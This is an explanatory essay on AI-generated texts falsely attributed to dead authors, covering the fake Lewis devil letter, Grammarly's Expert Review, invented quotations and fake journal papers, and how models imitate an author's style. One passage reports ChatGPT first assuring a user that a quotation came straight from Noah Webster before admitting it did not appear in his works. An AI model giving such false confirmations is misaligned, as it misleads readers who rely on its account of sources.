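# AI-generated writing falsely attributed to dead authors, and how it can be detected

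## What counts as false attribution, and why dead authors are exposed to it

False attribution means presenting a text as the work of someone who did not write it, whether by mistake or on purpose. In June 2020 a Facebook user posted a conversation about how a devil had filled hell by making people afraid of falling ill, called it a prophecy from 1942, and named C.S. Lewis, the Oxford scholar and Christian writer who died in 1963, as its author. Lewis wrote neither the conversation nor the book it supposedly came from, according to a Lead Stories fact-check from the same month, *C.S. Lewis Did NOT Pen A 'Prophesy'* (2020).

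The text sounded plausible because Lewis did write something like it. In *The Screwtape Letters* (1942), a senior devil, Screwtape, coaches his nephew Wormwood in tempting a human being. Nearly two years after the false "letter" (really a dialogue) appeared, O'Rourke (2022) debunked a version of it in *C.S. Lewis didn't write this pandemic-like passage*. A person almost certainly wrote it, since it appeared more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let anyone produce a passable imitation by typing a request. Texts from such programs now circulate under the names of dead authors too, and most of the difficulties they raise are already present in the devil letter.

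### Pastiche, forgery and the label

Pastiche is writing that imitates an author's manner without any claim that the author wrote it. *Double-Edged Imitation* (Nyqvist, 2010) distinguishes it from related deceptive practices by its openness. A forger puts a famous person's name on work that person did not produce, while a plagiarist puts his or her own name on somebody else's work.

Forgery is false attribution made in order to deceive. Bart Ehrman, a historian of early Christianity, defines it slightly more narrowly in *Why Did Ancient Christian Forgers Commit Forgery?*, as a book whose author falsely claims to be someone else, usually someone famous. This definition misses the common case in which someone attaches a false name to words they did not write. But Ehrman also usefully distinguishes motive from intention. Ancient forgers wrote for money, to discredit an enemy or to promote a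 doctrine they sincerely held, but all of them intended readers to believe the false name, so even those with pious motives were forgers.

Misquotation distorts something the author did say or write. Religion Unplugged's *C.S. Lewis, AI And The Temptation Of Easy Wisdom* (2025) describes how William O'Flaherty, who has spent more than a decade correcting false Lewis quotations, sorted 75 of them into "not Lewis", "almost Lewis" (real words with mistakes in them) and "not quite Lewis" (real words taken out of context). Only "not Lewis" is false attribution in the full sense. Misquotation and false attribution can be hard to tell apart, though. One of the most common false Lewis quotations is that humility is thinking of yourself less, not thinking less of yourself. Christianity Today's *Mere Misattribution?* (2024) traces the wording to the pastor Rick Warren, and an earlier version to two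 authors who were summing up Lewis's view before quoting him, so the idea may be fairly close to Lewis's even though the sentence is not his.

The devil letter could have fallen into nearly any of these categories without a change to its text. If its writer had signed it and put "after C.S. Lewis" at the top, it would have been a pastiche. People have imitated Screwtape from the start, and Lewis joked in his preface that anyone who had learned the knack could easily obtain such "script". His friend Charles Williams reviewed the book in the form of a devil's letter, which Magdalen College, Oxford, includes in an online exhibition. New Oxford Review's *Screwtape 2020* is a letter to "My Dear Wormwood" about the same pandemic, and its author published it openly. Under the heading "C.S. Lewis, 1942", the same kind of writing becomes a false attribution. It is also a forgery if whoever typed the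 heading knew Lewis hadn't written it. People who then passed it on in good faith spread a false attribution but did not commit forgery. A columnist who published the dialogue under their own byline would have committed plagiarism.

Nobody has established which of these things happened. O'Flaherty told Lead Stories that he did not know where the text came from, and that he had seen people add Lewis's name both on purpose, to borrow its authority, and by accident, as when a listener posts a pastor's paraphrase of Lewis as Lewis's own words. Joel Heck, a professor who has written four books on Lewis, suggested to O'Rourke that the text might be an attempt at a creative retelling. A writer's modesty can also lead to false attribution. Christianity Today's *Top 10 Misquoted Lines from C.S. Lewis* (2017) discusses an earlier fake letter to Wormwood, about politics, and speculates that a fan may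 have written it in Lewis's honour and not wanted the credit.

The change of attribution is documented for another text from the same spring. On 12 March 2020, a Facebook user named Heidi May posted a short dialogue in which Satan promises to close schools and businesses and Jesus promises to bring families back to the dinner table. May, who had not deceived anyone, later told Reuters that she wrote it while feeling overwhelmed. Porcella (2020) reported in *Did CS Lewis Write This Dialogue Between Jesus and Satan?* that by August, Facebook users had shared an image of the dialogue more than 2,700 times as something Lewis wrote in 1942.

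Labels can also be lost through ordinary editing. In 1690 the French moralist Jean de La Bruyère added to his *Caractères* a passage in the manner of the essayist Montaigne. To prevent confusion, he set it in italics, used old-fashioned spelling and attached a note identifying it as an imitation. Nyqvist reports that many editors later dropped the note, apparently as superfluous, and many modernised the spelling. Some put the passage in quotation marks, which made it look like a quotation from Montaigne.

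The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2026, in a dispute over a two-second musical sample, that the pastiche exception in European copyright law covers imitation that a person familiar with the original can recognise as such, but not concealed imitation (*The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'*). That seems right as a rule for artists, but it gives little protection against false attribution, because people familiar with Lewis were the least likely to be fooled by the devil letter.

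### What a language model changes

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how probable each possible next token is, a token being a word or a piece of one. To train it, its makers run it over an enormous collection of text and adjust its billions of internal numbers a little at a time, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. Further training on examples of useful answers turns it into a chatbot. The text that a user types in is the prompt. To produce a reply, the program picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the end of the prompt, and calculates again until the reply is complete. The name "Wormwood" is generally a very unlikely continuation of the words "My dear", but becomes a very likely one if the prompt has asked for a letter from Screwtape.

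The model does not look up what Lewis wrote. It can reproduce passages that occurred often in its training text, but it mostly produces new wording that tends towards the wording associated with Lewis's name. When a user asks for such a letter, the result is a pastiche, labelled as one by the request just above it in the chat. If the user copies only the reply into a Facebook post, that label is lost. The text is then in the same position as La Bruyère's passage without its note, except that removing the label takes seconds and can happen without anyone intending it.

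### Why the dead are exposed

While Lewis was alive, he could answer people who misrepresented him. In October 1958 the theologian Norman Pittenger attacked his work in the *Christian Century*, and the editor sent Lewis the article and offered to print a reply. According to Christianity Today, Lewis conceded a few minor points in his reply and complained that Pittenger had misquoted his book *Miracles*. Since his death in 1963, other people have had to reply for him. The C.S. Lewis Foundation, for example, disowned the devil letter on Facebook, as the Austrian fact-checking site Mimikama noted. But they have to argue from what they know of his books, whereas Lewis could have said firsthand that he didn't write something.

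Living people can also have words falsely attributed to them, though they can at least deny it. Soon after Pope Leo XIV's election, a stirring passage in praise of being "woke" went viral under his name. According to Religion Unplugged, fact-checkers needed extensive research to conclude that there was no evidence it was his.

Dead authors are exposed to false attribution by their authority as much as by their inability to object. Lewis's thirty-odd books still sell millions of copies a year. The Oxford scholar Michael Ward told Christianity Today that anyone with a reputation for being quotable attracts lines that the person passing them on wishes someone had said. Lewis's name also gave the devil letter a false date. Only an author from the past could make a complaint about lockdowns written in 2020 seem like a prophecy from 1942.

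Dead authors also leave imitators, human or machine, a large and stable sample to work from. An author's corpus is the body of his or her known writings, which others can use for comparison or for training a model. A dead author's corpus is finished, often carefully edited, and increasingly digital; anyone can download *The Screwtape Letters* from Project Gutenberg Canada. A few sound recordings of Lewis also survive, and videos in a synthetic version of his voice already circulate.

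The same finished corpus also helps fact-checkers. Snopes' *Is This a C. S. Lewis Quote from 1942?* (2020) tested May's dialogue by searching two digital copies of *The Screwtape Letters*, neither of which contained it, and a wider search found no trace of the words before March 2020. Sylvester's *Did CS Lewis Once Write About How 'Many Souls' Can Be Brought* checked the devil letter using a published collection of more than 1,500 verified Lewis quotations, and Heck could say that the phrase "instilled fear", which one version uses, occurs nowhere in Lewis's writing. Such a claim is hard to make about a living author, who may have used the phrase in a recent email. Known dates help as well. Lewis cannot have commented on anything after November 1963, and circulating versions of the devil letter differed on its origin. The version that Mimikama examined gave the year as 1941 and had a different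 title.

These checks work because the posts named or implied a book. They are much less useful against a text presented as newly found, since a genuine lost letter would be missing from the corpus too. In 1949 a poem called "La Chasse spirituelle" appeared in France as a lost work by Arthur Rimbaud. Its real authors, Akakia-Viala and Nicolas Bataille, confessed two days later, but many people still believed it was his, including the editor of the *Mercure de France*, which had printed the poem. Opinion turned only gradually, as critics judged the poem too bad to be Rimbaud's and spotted phrases copied from his known work. Nyqvist suspects that the poem would have been received more kindly as an open pastiche. If so, the critics' low opinion of it was partly a response to the scandal, and is weaker evidence about who wrote it than it seems. The copied phrases are better evidence because anyone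 can check them.

### Three separate questions

Someone faced with a suspect text usually wants to know whether it is "real", which involves three separate questions: whether the named author wrote it, whether a machine wrote it, and where it came from. Each requires different evidence. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing habits, addresses the first. AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a machine produced a passage, address the second but not the first. Provenance, the documented history of a text from its author to the present, addresses the third.

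Showing that a human wrote a text does not show that the named author wrote it. Neither a machine nor Rimbaud wrote "La Chasse spirituelle". A flawless AI detector, had one existed in 2020, would have correctly identified May's dialogue as human writing, but a reader would have been wrong to take that result as evidence that Lewis wrote it.

A genuine text can also be mistaken for a forgery. Lewis corresponded in Latin with an Italian priest, Giovanni Calabria. If someone posts a machine translation of one of those letters, Lewis wrote the letter but software chose every English word. A detector might well flag the translation, and a comparison with Lewis's English prose might show little resemblance. Anyone who took the detector's result as proof of forgery would be discarding a genuine text. The same risk applies to any author whom most readers know only in translation.

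The devil letter may have been translated into English. The title in the Facebook post, "The Devil's Letters to His Nephew", is an odd English name for *The Screwtape Letters* but very close to the book's Spanish title, *Cartas del diablo a su sobrino*, as given in the Uruguayan newspaper La Mañana. The English versions from June 2020 and February 2022 also present the same ideas in the same order (no hugging, lost jobs, blind faith in the newspapers, a voluntary concentration camp) but share few whole sentences, as one might expect of two translations of the same original. This is only an inference from the wording. If it is correct, a person other than Lewis composed the letter, and software may have supplied some of the English.

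Texts that mix genuine and generated writing are harder still, because they have no single author. If three generated paragraphs surround a genuine sentence from Lewis, a checker has to divide the text and ask who wrote each part.

A complete provenance can settle authorship on its own. If a text can be traced to a manuscript in Lewis's hand, a detector's result no longer matters. The devil letter can be traced only to anonymous posts, so its writer is unknown. Lewis can still be ruled out, because the people who used his name cited one book he never wrote and another that anyone can search to confirm the letter isn't there.

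## Documented cases

### Recorded lectures

Unlike the devil letter, a fake lecture on YouTube usually names no book that anyone could check. In late 2024, YouTube recommended a lecture on the benefits of keeping quiet to a newsletter writer who signs as Przemek (2024). The speaker was supposedly Neville Goddard, a twentieth-century mystic known for interpreting William Blake. The grainy audio sounded like a digitised old tape, and Przemek enjoyed it until the speaker advised the audience to find a space with no phones and "no electronics", which was unlikely advice from Goddard, who died in 1972.

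Przemek heard this as a reference to smartphones, and concluded that a language model had written the script and that other software had imitated Goddard's voice. The anachronism is good evidence that Goddard did not say the words (though people did have telephones in 1972), but a human scriptwriter could have made the same mistake. The channel, Infinite Motivation, had 300 of these lectures, which is better evidence of a machine. So is the business Przemek describes, in which people generate videos in bulk, give them titles adapted from viral videos, and earn money from the clicks. A reader commented on the post that the fake used "literally" in a loose modern way that the real Goddard never would have, which anyone could check against his recordings. Przemek ended up listening to a channel that had uploaded Goddard's lectures in 2012, too early for a modern language model to have written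 them.

William O'Flaherty, who corrects false Lewis quotations, described a larger operation to Religion Unplugged in 2025. A YouTube channel called "C.S. Lewis Sermons" had 811 videos, and anyone who knew how few recordings of Lewis survive would dismiss it at once. The channel carried a caveat that the voice might be "human or AI-assisted", that each word was "intentionally and uniquely crafted", and that the videos often drew inspiration from Lewis. A careful reader can work out that Lewis did not write the sermons, but not who or what did, and the caveat mentions AI only in connection with the voice. The channel also uses Lewis's name, and its website shows photographs of him and a misquotation that O'Flaherty had already debunked. Whether the sermons count as pastiche or false attribution depends on whether a viewer goes by the caveat or by the name and photographs. O'Flaherty thinks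 that well-meaning fans believe the videos because they like them, and never look at the books.

In *Feynman slop on YouTube*, the administrator of feynman.com complained about dozens of videos in which the physicist Richard Feynman, who died in 1988, appears to speak on subjects he never discussed in public. Some summarised his physics reasonably well, but the administrator called others "downright ridiculous, even dangerous". The complaint concerns convincing AI video and does not address who wrote the scripts, so it is decent evidence of false attribution but much weaker evidence of machine writing. As a remedy, the administrator linked to a curated playlist of genuine footage, which seems more practical than debunking dozens of videos individually.

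### Grammarly's Expert Review

Grammarly, a program that corrects grammar and spelling, sold machine-written advice under the names of real writers and scholars, some of them dead. Its owner, Superhuman, launched the feature, called Expert Review, in August 2025. According to *Class Action Complaint* (Angwin, 2026), a customer paying $12 a month submitted a piece of writing and saw a message that Grammarly was finding experts to review it. A second message included the words "Applying ideas from", a person's name and a line about that person's career. Short comments then appeared next to particular passages under the expert's name. Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as "inspired" by the expert, and another button inserted a sample of the new wording into the customer's text.

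Grammarly offered experts as reviewers without their agreement. Many were alive, such as the novelist Stephen King and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, but some were dead. Verena Krebs, a medieval historian at Ruhr University Bochum, posted a screenshot in which Grammarly offered the historian David Abulafia as a reviewer. He had died only weeks earlier, in January 2026, as Futurism reported. Grammarly also offered the late feminist author bell hooks, according to an article by Angwin excerpted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*.

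Grammarly's tool appears to have used prompted imitation, in which a user or a program tells a general language model whom to imitate. Shishir Mehrotra, Superhuman's chief executive, wrote that the tool drew on public information through other companies' language models, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026). Vanessa Heggie, a historian of science at the University of Birmingham, supposed instead that Grammarly was building a small language model out of each scholar's work. The results were not very good. One sentence that Grammarly proposed on behalf of Angwin, an investigative journalist, asked whether Meta could be "quietly leveraging this intimate information". Angwin found it clunky and oddly unspecific. Another comment under her name gave the generic advice to lead with personal stakes "to boost immediacy".

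Grammarly said in a disclaimer that its references to experts were for information only and implied no affiliation or endorsement. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that this kind of defence was "garbage", because the company had chosen to use the names to make its feedback seem more credible. He seems to be right, since Grammarly had no reason to display the names if they added nothing. Kaag had worked on a chatbot about Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* for a company called Rebind. He recorded thirty hours of commentary under contract, and the chatbot repeats his words verbatim, so readers get a living scholar's views on Thoreau rather than statements invented in Thoreau's name.

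Superhuman withdrew Expert Review on 11 March 2026, after about a week of bad publicity. Mehrotra apologised and called the experts' criticism valid. According to one reader on Language Log, the company had at first let people opt out, although they could not check whether Grammarly was using their names. Abulafia could not have opted out in any case. Angwin filed her lawsuit the same day, and TechRadar's *The feature was not a good feature* suggests that the suit prompted the withdrawal. Times Higher Education reports that the company announced the withdrawal before she filed, which fits Mehrotra's version.

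Angwin wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review used without consent. She argues that Superhuman took their names for commercial gain, and Superhuman calls her claims "without merit". The case went to Judge John G. Koeltl in the Southern District of New York. Law360's case page, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), lists no coverage after the filing, and there appears to have been no ruling. The New York statute that Angwin cites protects "any living person", so it does not cover Abulafia and hooks.

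Mehrotra has since said that he wants a version in which experts choose to take part and get paid. That would address Angwin's objection, but dead scholars cannot agree to take part. Chatbots would also still be able to imitate particular people. Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, how he, the journalist Nilay Patel and Stephen King would each edit a news story. Gemini wrote a detailed critique for each, along with conclusions in the style of Patel and King. In this case, though, Ulanoff had asked for the imitations and knew what they were.

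### Quotations that nobody can find

Invented quotations are much shorter than invented lectures and probably easier to produce by accident. Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, said he put words into people's mouths because he trusted chatbot summaries of reports and worked from them. The journalist Menno van den Bos found quotations that were AI-generated or otherwise made up in 15 of the 53 posts in Vandermeersch's newsletter, according to CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). Vandermeersch's employer, the publisher Mediahuis, suspended him. Vandermeersch said he should have presented the words as paraphrases, but the article's author, whom he had also misquoted, says there was nothing to paraphrase.

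Unlike dead authors, living people can object when they are misquoted. The technology journalist Kara Swisher, one of the writers whose names Grammarly had used, was also misquoted in a book about the future of truth, which credits her with a polished speech comparing a language model to a mirror. She told the New York Times by text message that she "never said that", according to FlowingData's *Book about future of truth contains generated quotes* (2026).

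The British political commentator Matt Goodwin self-published *Suicide of a Nation* in March 2026. The writer Andy Twelves went through the book and posted his findings on X. In *Did Matthew Goodwin use AI to write his book?*, Twelves lists apparently invented quotations from the dead authors Cicero, Livy, Noah Webster, Friedrich Hayek, James Burnham, Walker Connor and Roger Scruton. One has Hayek warning that "the most dangerous experiments are those conducted on entire societies", a sentence Twelves could not find anywhere else.

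Wright (2026), in *MattGPT*, checked more of Goodwin's quotations. Goodwin quotes Webster, the American lexicographer, as calling language "the tie that connects past with future". Webster actually wrote that "a national language is a band of national union", which is about the same subject but worded quite differently. Wright also couldn't find a line that Goodwin credits to the historian Christopher Lasch in any of Lasch's published work or interviews. When Wright asked ChatGPT about the Webster line, it first answered that the words came straight from Webster's writings. Asked for the source, it replied that they did not appear verbatim in his major works. This doesn't show that ChatGPT invented the line, because Wright had supplied it, but it does show that a chatbot's first confirmation of a quotation is unreliable.

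The case that Webster and Hayek never wrote these sentences is fairly strong, since both left large, searchable bodies of work in English. It is weaker for Cicero, who wrote in Latin, because a search for an English sentence can miss a free translation. The New World's *Has Goodwin used AI to write his new book* reports no record of Cicero saying "We must begin with the people closest to us". But Cicero does argue in *On Duties* that people should be most generous to those most closely connected to them, so by O'Flaherty's standards the quotation might be "almost Cicero".

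The evidence that AI made up the quotations is circumstantial. The book has only twelve references, by Wright's count, and three of them contain signs that Goodwin reached the source through ChatGPT. This proves that he used it, but not what he used it for. Goodwin says he used AI only to obtain datasets, which he checked against the originals, and calls Twelves's criticisms "spurious and false". Twelves also says that some of the book's phrasing reminds him of ChatGPT, such as its habit of describing things as happening quietly, but this is weak evidence because plenty of people write that way. Goodwin later defended the book in a debate with Twelves on the television channel GB News, but he had still not supplied a satisfactory source for the quotations when The Spectator Australia wrote about the affair.

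In August 2025, well before the book came out, the Barth's Notes blogger (*MattGPT*, 2026) noticed that Goodwin kept attributing rather banal maxims to figures such as Pericles, Cicero and Scruton, and that none could be traced online. A journalist suggested at the time that the line attributed to Scruton might be a ChatGPT invention. Hardly anyone paid attention until Twelves's thread went viral seven months later. In the meantime, anyone who searched for the Scruton line might have found Goodwin's use of it and taken that as confirmation. Wright worries that language models will pick up such quotations from the book and that people will come to treat them as real.

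### Whole texts under a false name

By early 2024 Amazon was selling machine-made biographies of people who had just died. After the death of Joseph Lelyveld, a former executive editor of the New York Times, his brother Michael found at least half a dozen, several of which had gone on sale the day he died. They falsely claimed that Lelyveld was a chain smoker and had reported from Vietnam. GPTZero, an AI-text detector, gave a 97 per cent chance that AI had created one of them, according to the Deccan Herald. The speed of publication is stronger evidence than the score, because it is hard to believe that several independent biographers had books about Lelyveld ready when he died.

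In these books the dead person is usually the subject, and the author's name is doubtful. Lori M. Graff was listed as the author of the books on Lelyveld and the country singer Toby Keith, among many others. The top Google result for that name was the obituary of a woman who died in 2016. The match may be a coincidence, or the publisher may have taken the name from an obituary page. If the publisher did take it, the books were falsely attributed to a dead person, but the case is unusual because the real Graff had no literary reputation to exploit. Her name would only have hidden whoever was collecting the money. Amazon said that it could not supply contact details for its publishers. It took down several of the biographies after reporters pointed them out, though its stated policy was to allow AI-generated books unless they created "a poor customer experience".

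In September 2024 a colleague asked Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering in Athens, for a short newsletter piece about his recent paper "Global Business Strategies in the Digital Age". Spinellis had not written it (Dominy, 2026, *Identity Theft in Academia*). It had appeared under his name in the *Global International Journal of Innovative Research*, which charges authors $500 an article.

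Spinellis (2025) describes in *False authorship* how he looked for similar articles in the same journal. The fake paper listed real, influential references but never cited them in the text, so he downloaded all 220 of the journal's articles and ranked them by number of in-text citations. He then read the 53 with the fewest. At least 48 appeared to be mostly AI-generated, and the other five showed signs of human involvement. Because he selected these 53 for a feature he associated with machine writing, the proportion can't be applied to the whole journal. The ten articles with the most in-text citations all seemed to be human work. He also ran a few articles from each group through Turnitin's AI-text detector, which gave scores between 82 and 100 per cent for five of the suspect articles and under 20 per cent for five of the others. The two methods agree at the extremes of the ranking, but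 he did not examine the articles in between.

Most of the professors at well-known universities whose names the journal used were falsely listed as authors in its earliest issues. Spinellis infers that the publisher wanted to look respectable before it attracted paying authors. Two of these professors, Christodoulos Floudas and Georges Guiochon, had died several years before the papers attributed to them were published. The Floudas paper gave his affiliation as Texas A&M University. Spinellis judged it to be AI-generated and found no citations in its text.

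Spinellis describes the articles as formulaic and without data, and it seems unlikely that anyone tried to make them sound like the men they were attributed to. The deception relied on readers seeing a name and a university and not checking further. The publisher also listed wrong contact addresses for many of the professors, probably so that readers would not reach them.

Living victims can have such papers removed, sometimes quickly. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who has more than a million followers on social media, found a fake paper under his name in April 2026, and the paper, the journal and its publisher vanished from the web within hours of him raising the alarm, Dominy reports. In Spinellis's case, the journal's website went down days after he raised the matter online and wrote to its other authors. It later came back with only the article under his name missing. The papers falsely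 attributed to Floudas and Guiochon, who were dead and could not complain, were apparently still there when Spinellis wrote.

NBC News' *Academic journals publishing fake AI generated stories* (2026) describes a network of fake journals that published more than a hundred AI-generated papers in a few months, some under the names of real professors. Vasant Dhar, who teaches data science at New York University, learned of the paper published under his name from a puzzled colleague in late March 2026. It was already on his Google Scholar profile.

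None of these cases involves a complete essay, letter or poem that someone passed off as the work of a famous dead intellectual and an investigator then showed to be machine-written. A confirmed example is hard to find, although one may well exist. This is partly because an investigator could, as with the devil letter, rule out the named author without learning who or what wrote the text.

### An author with no corpus

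Jianwei Xun is a useful comparison because he never existed. He was supposedly a Hong Kong philosopher who wrote *Hypnocracy*, a book about manipulation in the age of Trump and Musk that sold thousands of copies and was discussed at a round table in Cannes in February 2025. Sabina Minardi of the Italian magazine L'Espresso discovered that he did not exist after trying several times to interview him. Andrea Colamedici, an Italian essayist and publisher credited as the book's translator, had produced it with two AI platforms. The Spanish newspaper El País reported that it then withdrew an article that had drawn on the book, and Language Log's *Jianwei Xun* reproduces part of that report. Colamedici said that he had not meant to deceive anyone and wanted to provoke a critical discussion.

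Several readers of Language Log thought Xun was simply a pseudonym, and they have a point about harm to real people, since only Colamedici's reputation was at stake. But Xun had no earlier prose or known opinions, so nobody could check whether *Hypnocracy* was consistent with them. A suspicious new essay attributed to Hannah Arendt would be easier to test in this respect, because it could be compared with her many books. On the other hand, Minardi discovered that Xun was invented because he couldn't give an interview, which readers expect of a living philosopher but a forger who chose Arendt would never be asked to arrange.

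### Who notices

Many of these exposures relied on luck or carelessness. Goddard's script mentioned electronics. Grammarly displayed Abulafia's name to historians who knew he had just died. The publishers of fake papers picked a man who studies data for a living and another with a million followers. A text with no anachronism, attributed to someone whose admirers were not paying attention, would be less likely to be reported, so the known cases are probably worse made than the unknown ones. They are therefore poor evidence that machine-written fakes are usually easy to spot.

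For the same reason, the cases don't show how common the practice is. The 300 lectures and 811 videos were on two channels that somebody happened to find. To estimate a rate, an investigator would have to examine a random sample from a defined collection, such as everything posted under Lewis's name in a given month. Spinellis came closest to this by downloading an entire journal, but he then read the most and least suspicious articles instead of a random selection. He began his search because of a paper under his own name, and it led him to the papers under Floudas's and Guiochon's names, which complaints alone might never have brought to light.

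## How a language model imitates one author

The quality of a machine-made fake depends partly on how its maker used the model. The maker can get a model to imitate an author in three main ways: by naming the author in the prompt, by adding samples of the author's prose to the prompt, or by training the model further on the author's works. All three work by changing the probability that the model gives to each possible next token.

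### Probability and perplexity

Suppose a model scores the four tokens "My", "dear", "Wormwood" and a comma, first with no preceding text and then after a request for a letter from Screwtape. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Token | Probability without the request | Natural logarithm | Probability after the request | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
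| dear | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| Wormwood | 0.0001 | −9.21 | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| , | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| Sum | | −16.81 | | −1.13 |

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens, the formula is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p(token))

where p(token) is the probability that the model gave to each token, ln is the natural logarithm and exp is its inverse. Without the request, the average logarithm is −4.20, so the perplexity is exp(4.20), or about 67. After the request it is exp(0.28), or about 1.3. A perplexity of 67 is equivalent to a choice among 67 equally likely tokens at every step, and 1.3 is close to certainty. "Wormwood" alone contributes more than half of the first sum, so one unusual name can dominate the score of a short text.

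The same four tokens got two very different scores, so perplexity depends on the model and the prompt as well as the text. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, used this dependence on the model to find out what a model learns from a single author. They trained small models from scratch, each on the work of one of eight novelists, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain. They then measured each model's loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, on books kept out of training. In all ten runs, every model had its lowest loss on its own author's books.

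They then repeated the training on altered texts to see which features of the writing mattered. The models still learned reliable patterns for six of the eight authors from content words alone, for five from function words alone (small grammatical words such as "the" and "of"), and for three from part-of-speech labels alone. Those labels are a crude record of syntax, so the last result may understate how much grammar matters. An author's style is therefore spread across subject matter and function words, and a good imitation has to get both right.

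### Default style

A chatbot also has a default style that shows in whatever it writes. Much of this style seems to come from training on human preferences, in which raters choose between answers and the company adjusts the model towards the ones they choose.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before this training and one from after. Both continued the same 9,853 scientific abstracts. The word "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the earlier version's text and 51.4 times in the later version's. The later version used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier one, and it used 813 of them significantly more often than the human scientists.

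Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters could be responsible for the overused words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workers whom technology companies often hire as raters, and asked them to choose between paired abstracts with the same content. After the researchers excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, the rest chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4 per cent of the time. Training on a very large number of such choices could turn this tiny preference into a strong one in the model. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two versions of Llama differ in other ways and nobody trained a model on these ratings.

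Default style affects grammar too. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes an experiment in which essays written with language models had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote themselves, and a third more adjectives. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises a study in which chatbots used present participial clauses ("smiling at the thought") two to five times as often as people did. Models without the later training that makes them chatbots seem closer to human writers. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the model closest to human style overall was a version of Llama 3.1 without that training. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026), such models reused sentence structures about as often as people did, and every chatbot version reused them more often.

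### Naming the author

The wording that Lewis's name makes more probable comes from reviews, summaries and other people's parodies as well as his own books. This may be why, according to *Authorial Mimicry by Large Language Models*, stereotypes of the author play a large part in these imitations. The method works best for famous authors, because an obscure name would change the probabilities very little.

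A language model imitating one author captures topics and some syntax. *Beyond the surface* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, by having it write on nine themes that Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* shares with Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Its sentences averaged 13.5 words when the prompt named Hemingway and 17.7 when it named Shelley, which is in the right direction for both authors. On broader measures, including the frequencies of the 1,000 most common words, the imitations missed much of what distinguishes either author.

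A great deal of default style remains, as in the generic advice that Grammarly gave under Angwin's name.

### Supplying samples

A prompt can also include passages by the author. The model's internal numbers do not change, but it now uses the samples to predict each word, so their sentence lengths, punctuation and favourite words become more probable. In the Hemingway and Shelley experiment, adding samples moved the average sentence lengths further apart, to 13.0 and 19.8 words, though the results still overlapped considerably with GPT-4o's ordinary prose.

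In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested the method on more than 400 ordinary writers of emails, blogs, forum posts and news articles. They gave each model a summary of a text to write and, in most tests, five samples of the writer's prose. A program trained to recognise the writers then listed the five each text most likely came from. With samples, the list included the imitated writer for 60 per cent of GPT-4o's emails, compared with 29 per cent without them. For blogs, the figure rose from 17 to 39 per cent.

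For news articles the score was already 84 per cent with no samples. The researchers think this is because journalists cover distinct subjects, so the summary alone was enough to identify the writer. A score meant to measure style can therefore partly measure topic. Raising the number of samples from two to ten made very little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the target text made the emails much harder to attribute to the right person, apparently because a narrow selection shows less of a writer's range.

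Newer models have similar limits. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six of them, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus, about 2,100 words by each of 100 Amazon reviewers to imitate. Another program could tell whether a human or a particular model had written a review about 87 per cent of the time, so each model kept a recognisable style. Several contractions, such as "don't", appear twice in the list of words that best distinguished the writers, probably because some writers used straight apostrophes and others curly ones. If so, part of the program's success came from typography.

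Language models seem to pick up few of an author's set phrases from samples. Gupta and Ishihara found that reviewers repeated their own phrases from one review to the next more than the models repeated them, except for Gemini 3 Pro, which copied heavily from its samples. The models also imitated reviewers more closely when they wrote consistently, but a distinctive style made no reliable difference. If that holds for literature, Lewis's letters alone would be easier to imitate than a mixture of his letters, children's stories and scholarship.

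### Fine-tuning on the author's works

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller collection of text, here one author's works. It changes the model's internal numbers, so its imitation of the author's habits no longer depends on what fits into a prompt. Philosophers have fine-tuned a model on the works of Daniel Dennett, for example.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, training it to turn a plain description of a passage into the passage itself. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that this used on average 583 times as much text as prompts that contained 20 samples. Fine-tuning removed much of the model's default style, including its clichés. Those clichés had put trained writers off prompted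 imitations, but the writers preferred the fine-tuned model's versions to human ones. How much each author had written made little difference, so a small body of work is unlikely to protect an author from imitation.

Fine-tuning captures function words and syntax better than a prompt does, but it also picks up what the author wrote about. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, describe every author by two probability distributions. One, C, covers what the author tends to write about, and the other, S, covers how the author words a given piece of content, c. The probability of a passage t is then

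T(t) = ∫ S(t | c) dC(c)

or, in words, the chance that the author would put c that way, averaged over everything that he or she might write about. Only finished passages are available for training, so a model fine-tuned on *The Screwtape Letters* learns about devils along with Lewis's way of writing sentences. They rewrote passages in neutral wording, used these to locate the parts of the model's internal activity that track content, and suppressed those parts during fine-tuning. The resulting imitations were closer in style, copied less and kept better to the content requested. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning does mix the two up.

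### Copying

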